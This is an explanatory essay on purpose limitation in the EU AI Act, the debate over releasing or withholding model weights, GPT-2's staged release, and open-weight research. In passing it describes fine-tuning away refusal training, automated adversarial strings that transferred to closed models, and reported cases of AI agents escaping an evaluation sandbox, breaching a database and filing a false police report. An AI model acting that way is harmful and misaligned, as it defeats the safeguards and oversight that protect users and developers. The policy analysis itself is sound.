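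The forward-looking duty has a different problem. People can use a general-purpose model for most of the purposes on the high-risk list. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, describe researchers who used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. An honest assessment of a general-purpose model would find high-risk uses every time. The assessment can separate the few worrying narrow models from the many harmless ones, but it would flag every general-purpose model, and the scheme would become a licensing system for open-weight release. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier might accept that, since they list exceptionally large models among those they expect to be registered.

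So the proposal fits general-purpose models badly, although one of the reasons for it applies to them more strongly. A model that can look for signs of depression in anybody's emails gives its holder more power over strangers than the hospital's model does. But it has no purpose to inherit from its data. Legislators could instead have the developer or an authority set the permitted purposes at release. They could also apply the rule after fine-tuning. If a hospital fine-tunes a general-purpose model on its patients' recordings, the law could tie the fine-tuned version to the recordings' purpose without restricting the original model.

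### How "intended purpose" failed to fit general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act also relies on stated purposes, but uses them differently. Boine and Rolnick trace its notion of intended purpose to product law. For example, manufacturers of geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground, must follow one European standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony because it turned out to be two centimetres too tall for the competitions the buyer had wanted it for.

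The European Commission's draft of April 2021 applied this idea to AI. Its definition of intended purpose resembled the one for medical devices but also included the context and conditions of use. The intended purpose helped determine whether a system was high-risk and, if so, how accurate it had to be, which tests it had to pass and how long the provider had to keep logs.

OpenAI had released GPT-3, which had no intended purpose, ten months before the draft. Boine and Rolnick showed that the draft's rules assumed a developer would choose a system's purpose before building it. For example, a provider of a high-risk system had to choose training data with the right statistical properties for the people on whom customers would use it. A developer who does not know the use cannot know who those people are. A school or court that adopted a model like GPT-3 for a high-risk use would have had to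 meet the requirements itself, and Boine and Rolnick doubted that most public bodies had the resources. They thought that such users might break the law instead.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, tried several fixes. In November 2021 it proposed that general-purpose systems had no intended purpose and so should carry no duties. In May 2022 it reversed this, but exempted developers whose instructions excluded high-risk uses, the loophole that Kak and colleagues attacked. In November 2022 it left the details to later legislation, and OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 placed duties directly on foundation model developers. They included registration in an EU database, a requirement close to Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's register.

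### The rules in force in December 2026

The EU published the final Act in July 2024. It regulates AI systems by the risks of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The duties on models do not depend on any intended purpose, but Article 53 and its annexes require a developer to record the tasks the model is intended to perform, the kinds of system into which others can build it, and its acceptable-use policy. The developer must give this information to companies that build on the model, and to the Commission's AI Office on request. These provisions do not limit how many tasks a developer can list, or stop anyone from using the model for an unlisted task.

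A second tier covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, including with deliberate attacks, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Systemic risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object to measuring a social risk by counting operations. A depression detector might need only a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations and still do a great deal of harm if misused.

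A developer who publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence is exempt from preparing the documentation described above, unless the model poses systemic risk. The developer must still have a copyright policy and summarise the training data. The Act therefore requires the least documentation of intended tasks for models that anyone can copy and reuse, which is nearly the reverse of what Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier recommend.

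Under Article 25, a company that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use legally becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, confirms that this still holds. The original provider must normally give the new one the information and technical access it needs, unless the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Even then, a model developer must still document the model for companies that build on it. This exemption preserves a weaker form of the May 2022 loophole. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reports that some developers were already excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies to reduce their exposure.

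The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An amending law, Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, took effect on 27 July. It delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring until 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products until 2 August 2028. It did not suspend or delay the obligations on general-purpose models (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*).

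The table compares how the three sets of rules treat the hospital example, assuming that the recordings and weights really are anonymous and that the company sells life or health insurance, which the Act lists as high-risk.

| Step | GDPR | AI Act, once the high-risk rules apply | Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer obtains the recordings and trains a model | Does not apply | Permitted, with duties on data quality | Forbidden for this purpose |
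| Hospital sells the insurer its model | Does not apply | Permitted | Forbidden for this purpose |
| Insurer runs the model on a caller | Permitted with valid consent | Permitted, with high-risk duties | Forbidden |

The Act would make the insurer's use safer in some respects, since the insurer would have to test the model for accuracy and might discover the problem with healthy callers. It would not require that the patients had agreed to such a use. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, writing before the final text was available, noted that the negotiated version required providers of high-risk systems to be transparent about the original purpose of the data collection, but did not require the new purpose to be compatible with it.

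### Purposes that are too broad

The obvious way around the proposal is to state a purpose so broad that it excludes nothing. Even Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's own example, "medical care", is fairly loose. It prevents an insurer from using the depression model, but a hospital could still run the model on every visitor who speaks to reception. A chatbot developer could meet the requirement by writing "assisting users with text".

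Supporters of binding models to a purpose argue that a supervisory authority, and not the provider alone, should decide a model's purpose. They add that the law could list permitted and prohibited purposes in advance, as the proposed European Health Data Space did for the reuse of medical records. That draft allowed reuse for public-health monitoring and teaching, and prohibited using the records to exclude people from an insurance contract.

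Such a list would cover the insurer's use by banning it outright, and would protect callers just as well if the hospital had never stated a purpose. A stated purpose adds protection only against harmful uses missing from the list. This is an advantage, because nobody will think of every harmful use beforehand, but it depends on the purpose being narrow. A general-purpose model's stated purpose would be broad, so nearly all the protection would come from the list.

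Developers can also game the rule in the other direction, by claiming a narrower purpose than they expect the model to serve. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier warn that providers might do this to stay out of the Act's high-risk category, and the acceptable-use policies that Bertuzzi describes suggest that providers are tempted to. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that supervisors compare the registered purpose with how people actually use the model.

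### Uses that nobody foresaw

People who work with data have long disliked purpose limitation. Grafenstein (2018) opens a book on the principle by noting that it is usually considered a barrier to data-driven innovation. The complaint is stronger for general-purpose models, whose developers keep discovering abilities they did not plan. OpenAI did not train GPT-4 to play chess, but the model could play, though badly, and Boine and Rolnick think it probably learned the game from descriptions in its training text. Limiting models to the purposes their developers had in mind would have ruled out many uses that people now value.

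Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their rule promotes research, because volunteers will share data more readily if the law protects them from abuse of the results. They also do not want to extend the AI Act's obligations to research projects, only to register and limit a model's purposes once researchers have trained it. This reply is reasonable where the data come from volunteers, but it does not apply to web text, because nobody asked those writers to contribute.

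The strict version has a drawback even in the hospital. Suppose the researchers find that their model also detects early signs of Parkinson's disease. The patients gave their recordings for psychiatric research, and Parkinson's is a neurological disease. Ordinarily the hospital could ask them for new consent, but it has anonymised the recordings and no longer knows whom to ask. A rule that allowed compatible purposes would permit this use, which is a good argument for the looser wording on the project page, despite its vagueness.

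The objection about lost value should also account for harmful unforeseen uses. Boine and Rolnick mention researchers who took an open-source model for discovering drugs, reversed its preference for non-toxic molecules, and obtained 40,000 candidates for chemical weapons. The model had a clear, beneficial purpose, and its developers could have tested it thoroughly for that purpose without learning that it could be used this way.

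### The cost of supervision

Somebody has to read the risk assessments, keep the register and check what people do with the models. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier try to limit the expense by requiring registration only when an assessment finds a high-risk secondary use, and by using the AI Act's existing database and AI Office. In their talk *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, which has the same title as their paper, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2025) were still discussing criteria for deciding which models to register, monitor or restrict.

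The EU's recent record suggests that its regulators would struggle to decide on the purposes of thousands of additional models. European standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that the high-risk rules rely on, and by October 2026 they had published one. The missing standards were among the reasons for the delay of those rules to December 2027. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels mainly bought itself time.

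The initial duties would also fall on everyone who trains or reuses a model, before any threshold applies. A student who fine-tunes a downloaded model would have to establish why its training data was originally collected. At present the student usually couldn't, because Mozilla found that even developers who call their models open seldom disclose enough about the data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier could fairly respond that developers should therefore be made to disclose it. They also point out that people harmed by a model rarely go to court, so leaving enforcement to individuals requires little of regulators mainly because little enforcement happens.

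### Whether the rule helps open publication

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier claim that purpose limitation would help developers publish models openly. They argue that it regulates how people use a model and does not forbid anyone to publish one. The creator would state a purpose in advance, which would bind everyone who later used, modified or republished the model. A statute would impose this duty, so it would reach even people who never agreed to a contract, an advantage over behavioural-use licences.

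The claim is most convincing for a developer like the hospital. Under current law, an ethics committee that worries about insurers has a good reason to keep the depression model private. If the law made insurers' use of it illegal, the committee could more easily agree to publish it, and other clinics would benefit. The protection would depend on enforcement, however, and an insurer that hid the model inside a larger one would be hard to catch.

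They also argue that the Act's exemption encourages developers to publish for the wrong reason, to avoid the cost of compliance. Their evidence is that the French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B promptly after the EU announced the exemption in December 2023. This evidence is weak, because a company has to train a model long before releasing it, and Mistral had already published the weights of earlier models.

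For general-purpose models the claim is much weaker. Almost any capable model would have to go on the register, so its developer could publish the weights only with the authority's permission. An authority that took Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's account of informational power seriously would often refuse and require hosted access. Open source also generally means that anyone may use the software for any purpose, so a model legally confined to one purpose would not qualify, however freely it circulated.

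## The case for withholding the most capable models

A licence that restricts a model to stated purposes deters people who have something to lose, such as an insurer that risks a fine if it misuses a hospital's model. It will not deter a terrorist who has downloaded the weights, and nobody can take the weights back. People who want developers to withhold their most capable models start with these two points.

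In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept that open publication has done much more good than harm in software and, up to 2023, in AI, but argue that developers should not publish the weights of models that could cause extreme harm, "at least not initially". As a yardstick for extreme harm, they cite tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They think the models of 2023 had arguably not reached that level, but that developers should assume the next generation might.

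### A decision that cannot be reversed

Wrongly publishing a model is a more serious mistake than wrongly withholding it, because a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a published one. The developer therefore has to decide with whatever it knows on the day of release.

Tests before release are also less reliable for a model whose weights are published than for a hosted one, because people who download the weights can change how the model behaves. Seger and colleagues report that a user could remove Stable Diffusion's safety filter by deleting one line of code. Some developers instead train the model to refuse harmful requests. But someone with about one graduate course's knowledge of machine learning can fine-tune the model to stop refusing, or to add dangerous knowledge that the developer left out. A company that offers fine-tuning through an API can at least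 inspect the training examples its customers send.

Publishing one model's weights can help people bypass the safeguards of other models. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to search automatically for strings of characters that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were private.

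Once a model's weights are public, the cost of running it does little to prevent misuse. Seger and colleagues estimate that the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, while anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. An attacker looking for one flaw in a power grid's software may need only a few good answers, so the total bill could be small.

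The developer also cannot rely on updates. People install a new version of a browser because it protects them, but a safety update to a model usually removes an ability, and anyone who wants that ability will keep the old version.

### Why open-source software is an imperfect guide

Programmers reasonably reply that when a program's code is public, defenders can find its flaws too, and there are usually more defenders than attackers. Seger and colleagues agree that this often holds for software. To see whether it holds for AI, they use questions from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe: whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, how many people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt them.

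Publishing a flaw in a web browser makes sense because attackers would probably have found it themselves, a programmer can repair it completely, and an automatic update can deliver the repair to nearly everyone. But if a model can coach an amateur through growing a dangerous virus, no software patch can protect the victims. The defence might be a vaccine, or a rule that companies selling synthetic DNA must check what their customers order, and either could take years.

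Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative and say the balance will differ between models and fields. Their conclusion is more convincing for biology than for computer security, where a model that finds a security flaw in a program can often help the program's owner fix it.

### What they would do instead of publishing

Seger and colleagues look for less risky ways to get each of three benefits of openness: outside scrutiny, faster progress and wider control. For scrutiny, they suggest giving auditors early access, building special APIs for researchers, and paying members of the public to report safety failures. OpenAI tried such payments with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, though few revealed a problem that its own testers had missed.

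They also suggest a staged release through an API, with a larger version of the model at each stage. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards between stages, that is a strong sign that it should not publish the weights, because anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards.

They doubt that publishing weights gives the public much say over AI, because training a leading model still takes money and computers that few organisations have. They would rather have citizens' panels deliberate on decisions such as whether to release a model, and have governments tax and redistribute the profits.

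Supporters of withholding admit that the substitutes for open release don't provide all its benefits. Research into how a model works internally needs nearly full access. A developer that picks its own examiners may also pick friendly ones, so supporters want an independent body to decide who gets access. Sharing the weights with approved researchers risks a leak. The weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, a week after Meta began sharing them this way.

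### Working out when to wait

A little algebra shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a developer could publish a model's weights today or in *m* months. Each month of availability is worth *b* to the public, so waiting costs *m × b*. Publishing carries a probability *p* of an irreversible loss *L*, which makes the expected loss *p × L*. If the developer waits, there is a chance *d* that the delay reveals the danger and somebody averts it. The expected loss then falls to *p × (1 − d) × L*. Waiting therefore saves *p × d × L*, and it is the better choice when

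*p × d × L > m × b*

Suppose a model is worth $200 million a month, and releasing it now carries a 1% chance of a $500 billion loss. A six-month delay would have a 40% chance of averting that loss. Waiting would then cost $1.2 billion and save an expected $2 billion, so the developer should wait. These numbers are invented, and the table changes them one at a time.

| Belief | Changed number | Saved by waiting | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
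|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | $2 billion | $1.2 billion | Wait |
| Criminals can already get most of this help elsewhere | *p* = 0.5% | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | Publish |
| A rival will soon publish something similar | *d* = 10% | $0.5 billion | $1.2 billion | Publish |
| Open research is worth twice as much | *b* = $400 million | $2 billion | $2.4 billion | Publish |
| The worst case is a severe pandemic | *L* = $5 trillion | $20 billion | $1.2 billion | Wait |

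Most people on both sides accept that a pandemic would be terrible and that weights stay public once released. They disagree mostly about *p*, the danger that a particular release adds, and about *d* and *b*. Those who favour withholding tend to reply that when *L* is large enough, even a small *p* justifies it. The arithmetic is correct, but the same argument applies to any imaginable disaster, so they still need a reason to think that *p* is not vanishingly small.

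Under the rule, the same person might also offer a model to the public through an app but refuse to publish its weights, because a developer can switch off a hosted model after the first incident. If that would prevent nine-tenths of the loss, *L* falls to $50 billion and waiting saves only $0.2 billion, so there is no reason to delay hosted access.

Never publishing a model means waiting for its whole useful life, with *d* equal to 100%. With the starting numbers, this avoids $5 billion in expected losses, which equals 25 months of benefit. If a model will be obsolete in two years, never publishing it is therefore slightly better than publishing it today. Waiting six months is better than either, because the remaining 18 months of benefit are worth $3.6 billion and the remaining expected loss is $3 billion. Useful lives can be short. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and has already set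 a date to retire it.

### Estimates for models that could help to make a bioweapon

Estimates of these quantities are rare. One comes from *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a forum post written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it released the model in hosted form with extra safeguards. The post discusses what would happen if somebody published the weights of a model that really had this ability.

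One writer estimates that releasing the weights of highly capable models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with keeping the models behind good safeguards. Nearly all of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large event. The writer puts the toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thinks that open weights would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". A rise of 0.1% gives only 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take a rise of about 0.33% or a worse pandemic. The writer says that the estimate is very uncertain and depends heavily on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. One reader thought 0.1% was too low, while another pointed out that terrorists have many easy ways to do great damage and seldom use them.

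If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the expected damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to raise GDP by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than hosted access to the same model would, and the writer doubts that it would.

The post nevertheless ends up closer to the other side. Its writer thinks there is roughly a 30% chance that AI systems will eventually take over from humans, and puts expected deaths from AI at perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion of the eight billion people alive. Open weights might reduce that risk, because safety researchers outside the companies could study the models' internals and the public would see what AI can do. A year of open weights would save as many lives as it took if it cut the larger risk by one part in 16,000. The writer concludes that the benefits probably outweigh the harms at this level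 of capability, but declines to campaign for release, calling it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and says that a company that published such weights on its own authority would be acting aggressively.

When one number is this large, the result depends on whether open weights help with the larger risk at all. One reader replied that safety researchers had hardly used the biggest open models of the time, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and worked mostly with much smaller ones. If that is typical, developers could withhold their largest models with little harm to safety research. Another reader feared that states such as North Korea, which probably could not train a leading model themselves, would fine-tune a published one.

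The writer's view changes for more capable models. Publishing weights would probably do net harm once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, copy themselves and survive without human help, or significantly accelerate the design of new bioweapons. Release would then add to the larger risk it was supposed to reduce.

### GPT-2, the first large test

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on the text of 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt with a page of fairly coherent prose, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish a paper and a version less than a tenth of the size, but withhold the full weights, training code and dataset. It feared that people would use the model to produce misleading news,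 impersonate others, and automate spam and abusive posts. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some other groups could build such a model, but hoped that withholding its own would limit how many could at first and give the field time to talk.

The next day Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, estimated that a team could train GPT-2 in a month on 80 rented processors for about $50,000, or perhaps double that after some trial and error (Howard, 2019, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*). Withholding the model therefore kept it from small organisations but not from a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, which was the misuse he considered most likely. He thought the best defence was for the people under attack to have the same tools. But he also valued a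 couple of months' warning, and he said he did not know whether OpenAI should publish.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, was more critical. OpenAI had described its approach as "responsible disclosure", a computer-security term for keeping a product's flaw quiet while the manufacturer repairs it, then publishing it. The EFF objected that no manufacturer could repair society's exposure to fake text and that OpenAI had given no date for publication. It also complained that OpenAI had listed dangers without rigorous analysis and had shown the full model to a few journalists but not to academics. It feared that other private laboratories would copy the secrecy, and it asked OpenAI to give academics full access.

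Eric Zelikman, then a student at Stanford, defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). His main worry was astroturfing, or faking popular support. Fake comments in the American net neutrality debate had been detected because their wording was nearly identical, but GPT-2 could have written each one differently. Zelikman expected a copy of the model to appear online within a few months whatever OpenAI did, and he favored lending it to non-profit institutions under contract for defined research. He valued the decision mostly as practice on a fairly harmless model, before the field had to decide about a dangerous one.

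OpenAI then released the model in stages. It published a version with 355 million weights in May and one with 774 million in August, and shared the larger models with outside partners for study. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None had published a full-size model, and some, including Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, had deliberately held back their own large models. This outcome is better than Howard's calculations would suggest, because a delay can still work if the few groups able to end it choose not to. By November, however, other groups had released larger language models. OpenAI kept to its schedule, partly to complete its test of staged release.

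OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model that month. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people had rated the credibility of the model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. Other partners had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadism and anarchism. OpenAI's own detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on the detector alone. The company had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

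That finding is modest evidence against the more alarming predictions. It covered nine months in which the public had only the smaller versions, and OpenAI could not see what people did with copies on their own machines. Under the decision rule, GPT-2 was a weak candidate for withholding anyway, because the possible loss was far smaller than from a pandemic and OpenAI expected others to catch up.

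Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intention behind the practice but questioned "all the fanfare". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said that the field needed historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. The forum writer of 2025 finds this reasoning unpersuasive, because it means picking a large fight over a release that may do little harm. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing their access if they reported something unflattering.

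### Withholding until when?

Some people who favour withholding want developers to hold a model back until it passes certain tests. Others want to wait until society can cope with it, and a few would never release it. In 2019 OpenAI wanted time both to test GPT-2 for bias and to let the public get used to convincing machine-written text.

The most definite position is to withhold models until they pass tests, because a test gives a result. Seger and colleagues want a rigorous risk assessment before developers release any highly capable model's weights, including a check on what people could do by fine-tuning it. Developers who give their strongest models only to vetted users in 2026 are applying a milder form of the idea. Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June 2026, would apply the idea earlier, during development. In September the state asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing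 new models without outside oversight. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company then paused training of its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards.

Seger and colleagues also support withholding some models until society has prepared, since they expect these to become safe to publish as society grows more resilient. Some heads of AI companies share this view and have supported slower development so that safety measures can catch up (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). But it is hard to know when society is ready, and a developer cannot make it ready alone. The EFF's complaint about the missing date applies fully here. A specific condition would help. For example, a developer could promise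 to publish once the law requires much better screening of DNA orders, with serious checks on customers. The forum writer thinks such screening could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, though not from models that can help to design new weapons.

Neither Seger and colleagues nor the forum writer argues that the most capable models should never be released. The closest proposal in 2026 is a lawsuit that would stop developers from building them at all. On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and three other American nonprofits (the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, reports that the nonprofits want the court to forbid the companies from developing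 or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on that date. The nonprofits also want to stop AI systems from conducting research on more capable AI by themselves.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on California's law against unfair competition and takes much of its evidence from the companies. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites a filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs list things AI agents have already done, including breaking into an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

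The leading example is from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a closed environment during an internal security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals, but doesn't stop it from causing harm while it runs on the developer's own computers. Anyone who takes that danger seriously has a reason to object to building the model, whether or not the developer releases it.

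Hetzscholdt considers the evidence of control failures substantial but the request for a freeze much harder to defend. The plaintiffs tend to treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it, yet people use aircraft and medicines whose behaviour nobody can predict with certainty. As of 13 November no court had ruled, and Bot Mutiny found no response from any defendant on file. Even a complete victory would bind only the five companies, so Moonshot AI and Zhipu, the Chinese developers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, could go on publishing weights.

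## The case for open release: fundamental research and reproducibility

Scientists would be affected if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) found that 44% of papers relying on a single family of language models in 2026 used an open-weight one. Chinese families such as Qwen and DeepSeek drove the recent growth in open-weight use, while use of Llama and the French Mistral models fell between 2025 and 2026. Many scientists use a model as a tool, for example to label data. Others study the model itself and have no task for it to perform. Much of the argument for releasing weights without conditions on use rests on this research into the models themselves.

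### Research that has no use to declare

It is harder to state a specific purpose for fundamental research than for an application. A hospital can say what it wants from a transcription model, but a researcher studying why models memorise some sentences and not others has no application in mind. She could declare "understanding language models" as her purpose, but that would exclude about as few uses as "assisting users with text". She also cannot list her findings in advance, because the experiment is meant to discover them.

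Such findings can be unplanned. In 2023, the research group EleutherAI and its partners published Pythia, a set of models built to study how language models learn (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). While checking that the models worked properly, they came across three results that contradicted common beliefs in the field. Removing near-duplicate text from the training data brought no clear benefit. A design shortcut that other teams had blamed for making small models worse did no harm. BLOOM, another group's multilingual model, seemed to lose less performance from learning many languages than people had assumed.

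Khlaaf's argument gives little reason to prevent this kind of work, but a developer cannot publish weights for researchers only. It also cannot choose the right researchers in advance, because it does not know which questions will matter or who will think of them.

### EleutherAI's argument

EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers using donated computing power. It set out its reasons for open release while it was building a public counterpart to GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through an API. Its main argument concerns safety research, and it has four steps:

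1. The first AI system that transforms society might be a much larger version of today's language models, with no new scientific idea behind it. Studying current models would then be direct preparation.
2. Research into how a model works internally needs the model itself, and an API does not provide that.
3. Some abilities worth studying appear only in large models. One is learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Researchers therefore need large models as well as small ones.
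4. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so models of that size were not "world-endingly dangerous". Researchers could study them before more dangerous ones arrived.

EleutherAI also thought that withholding such models was futile, which is a separate claim about how much danger a release adds.

The fourth step limits the conclusion, because GPT-3's harmless record was evidence only about models of similar ability. EleutherAI accepted this and said it would not release a model with, say, a quadrillion weights, because "no one could know what such a system might be capable of". So the argument supports publishing models that match what is already in use, but not publishing the first model of a new generation. This limit is awkward given the third step, because if important abilities appear only as models grow, the newest and largest model is the one most worth studying and the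 one whose dangers people understand least.

Stanford HAI's *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models* (2023) reports that Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, called for "radical transparency, at least by some people" at a workshop that year, because many research and policy questions need it. She did not think that every developer had to be transparent about everything. Her position is compatible with withholding a few models, provided that somebody else publishes good ones.

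### What different studies need

EleutherAI's second step is correct only for some research. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines which scientific questions researchers can answer with a closed model.

Some researchers need only the text that a hosted model returns. A single successful output, for example, is enough to show that a machine can do a task. A psychologist who studies how chatbots affect people should use the chatbots that people actually talk to, most of which are closed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the answers that two versions of GPT-4 gave to the same questions.

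A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, but a hosted product usually returns only the words selected. Michaelov and colleagues describe a test in which a camper without a pillow stuffs an old sweater with either "leaves", which would work, or "water", which would not. A model that has learned something about the physical world should give "leaves" the higher probability, even if neither word is the most probable. Asking a chatbot which word makes more sense partly tests how well it answers questions, which favours models with more fine-tuning.

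**Internal activations** are the numbers that pass between a model's nodes while it processes a sentence. Researchers read them to try to find out which parts of a model do what. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2024), cited by Michaelov and colleagues, looked inside models as they learned grammar and found that their internal state changed abruptly. The models' finished text alone would not have revealed this. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that gives outsiders access to its internal states.

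With a model's weights, a researcher can alter the model or calculate how a small change in the prompt would affect its answer. The search for strings of characters that defeat safety training depended on this access. Supporters of withholding cite that search as an argument against open weights, but it is equally an example of researchers using open weights to find a flaw in closed products, whose owners could then work on it.

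Each of Pythia's 16 models comes with 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. Biderman and colleagues used them to test whether a model answers more accurately when a question's terms are common in its training text. In models with at least 2.8 billion weights, this link appeared only after 65,000 training steps, 45% of the way through, and it was largely absent from smaller models. A researcher with only the final weights could have found the link but not when it began.

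Researchers need a model's training data to trace its abilities to the text it learned from. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) did this for Olmo 3 7B by estimating how strongly each document influenced the model's answers on a test. Estimates for single documents were too noisy to use, so the study grouped the documents into 576 combinations of 24 formats and 24 topics. Questions about social situations and questions about science drew on clearly different groups. The study then made the model "unlearn" influential topics. Forgetting literature, for example, lowered its social reasoning score more than forgetting randomly chosen text did, though this is only partial evidence of cause and effect. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* adds that writing rich in dialogue had an outsized influence.

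Some experiments need a model's checkpoints, training data and training code together. To study gender bias, Biderman and colleagues started from saved checkpoints and repeated the last 7% of training and, separately, the last 21%, with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. Bias fell on the test they were targeting. They also needed to know the order of the training data to test whether a model is more likely to memorise a passage that appears early or late in training. They found that the position made no difference.

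### Pythia's successors

Pythia is now badly out of date. Ai2 notes that the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and can take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Ai2's Olmo family has largely taken over Pythia's role. *Olmo 3* describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, which the institute released in November 2025 along with their data, code and checkpoints. In September 2026 Ai2 reported that the company Goodfire had used this material to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and to test fixes. Ai2 also lists outside studies of gaps in its models' medical knowledge and of their reuse of human-written text. Outsiders thought of all these research questions, though an institute that promotes openness will naturally choose flattering cases.

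The latest Olmo release, Olmicro, is deliberately small. Training its smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight chips, and training its largest takes about a week on 16 of these machines, so a university group could plausibly repeat at least the smaller runs. Small models are useful only if findings from them apply to larger ones. Ai2 fitted a line to the average test scores of the four smaller Olmicro models and predicted the fifth model's score to within 0.3 points. That is encouraging, but the fifth model is only ten times the size of the first, and an average can hide an ability that appears suddenly.

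Researchers mostly use small models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 published papers on language technology and found that the median open-weight model in them had 8 billion weights. But many groups might study larger models if they could afford to run them.

### Three ways to repeat an experiment

Scientists trust a finding more when others can repeat it. A finding about a language model can be repeated in three ways. Suppose a researcher in March 2023 reports that, 84% of the time, GPT-4 can tell whether a number is prime.

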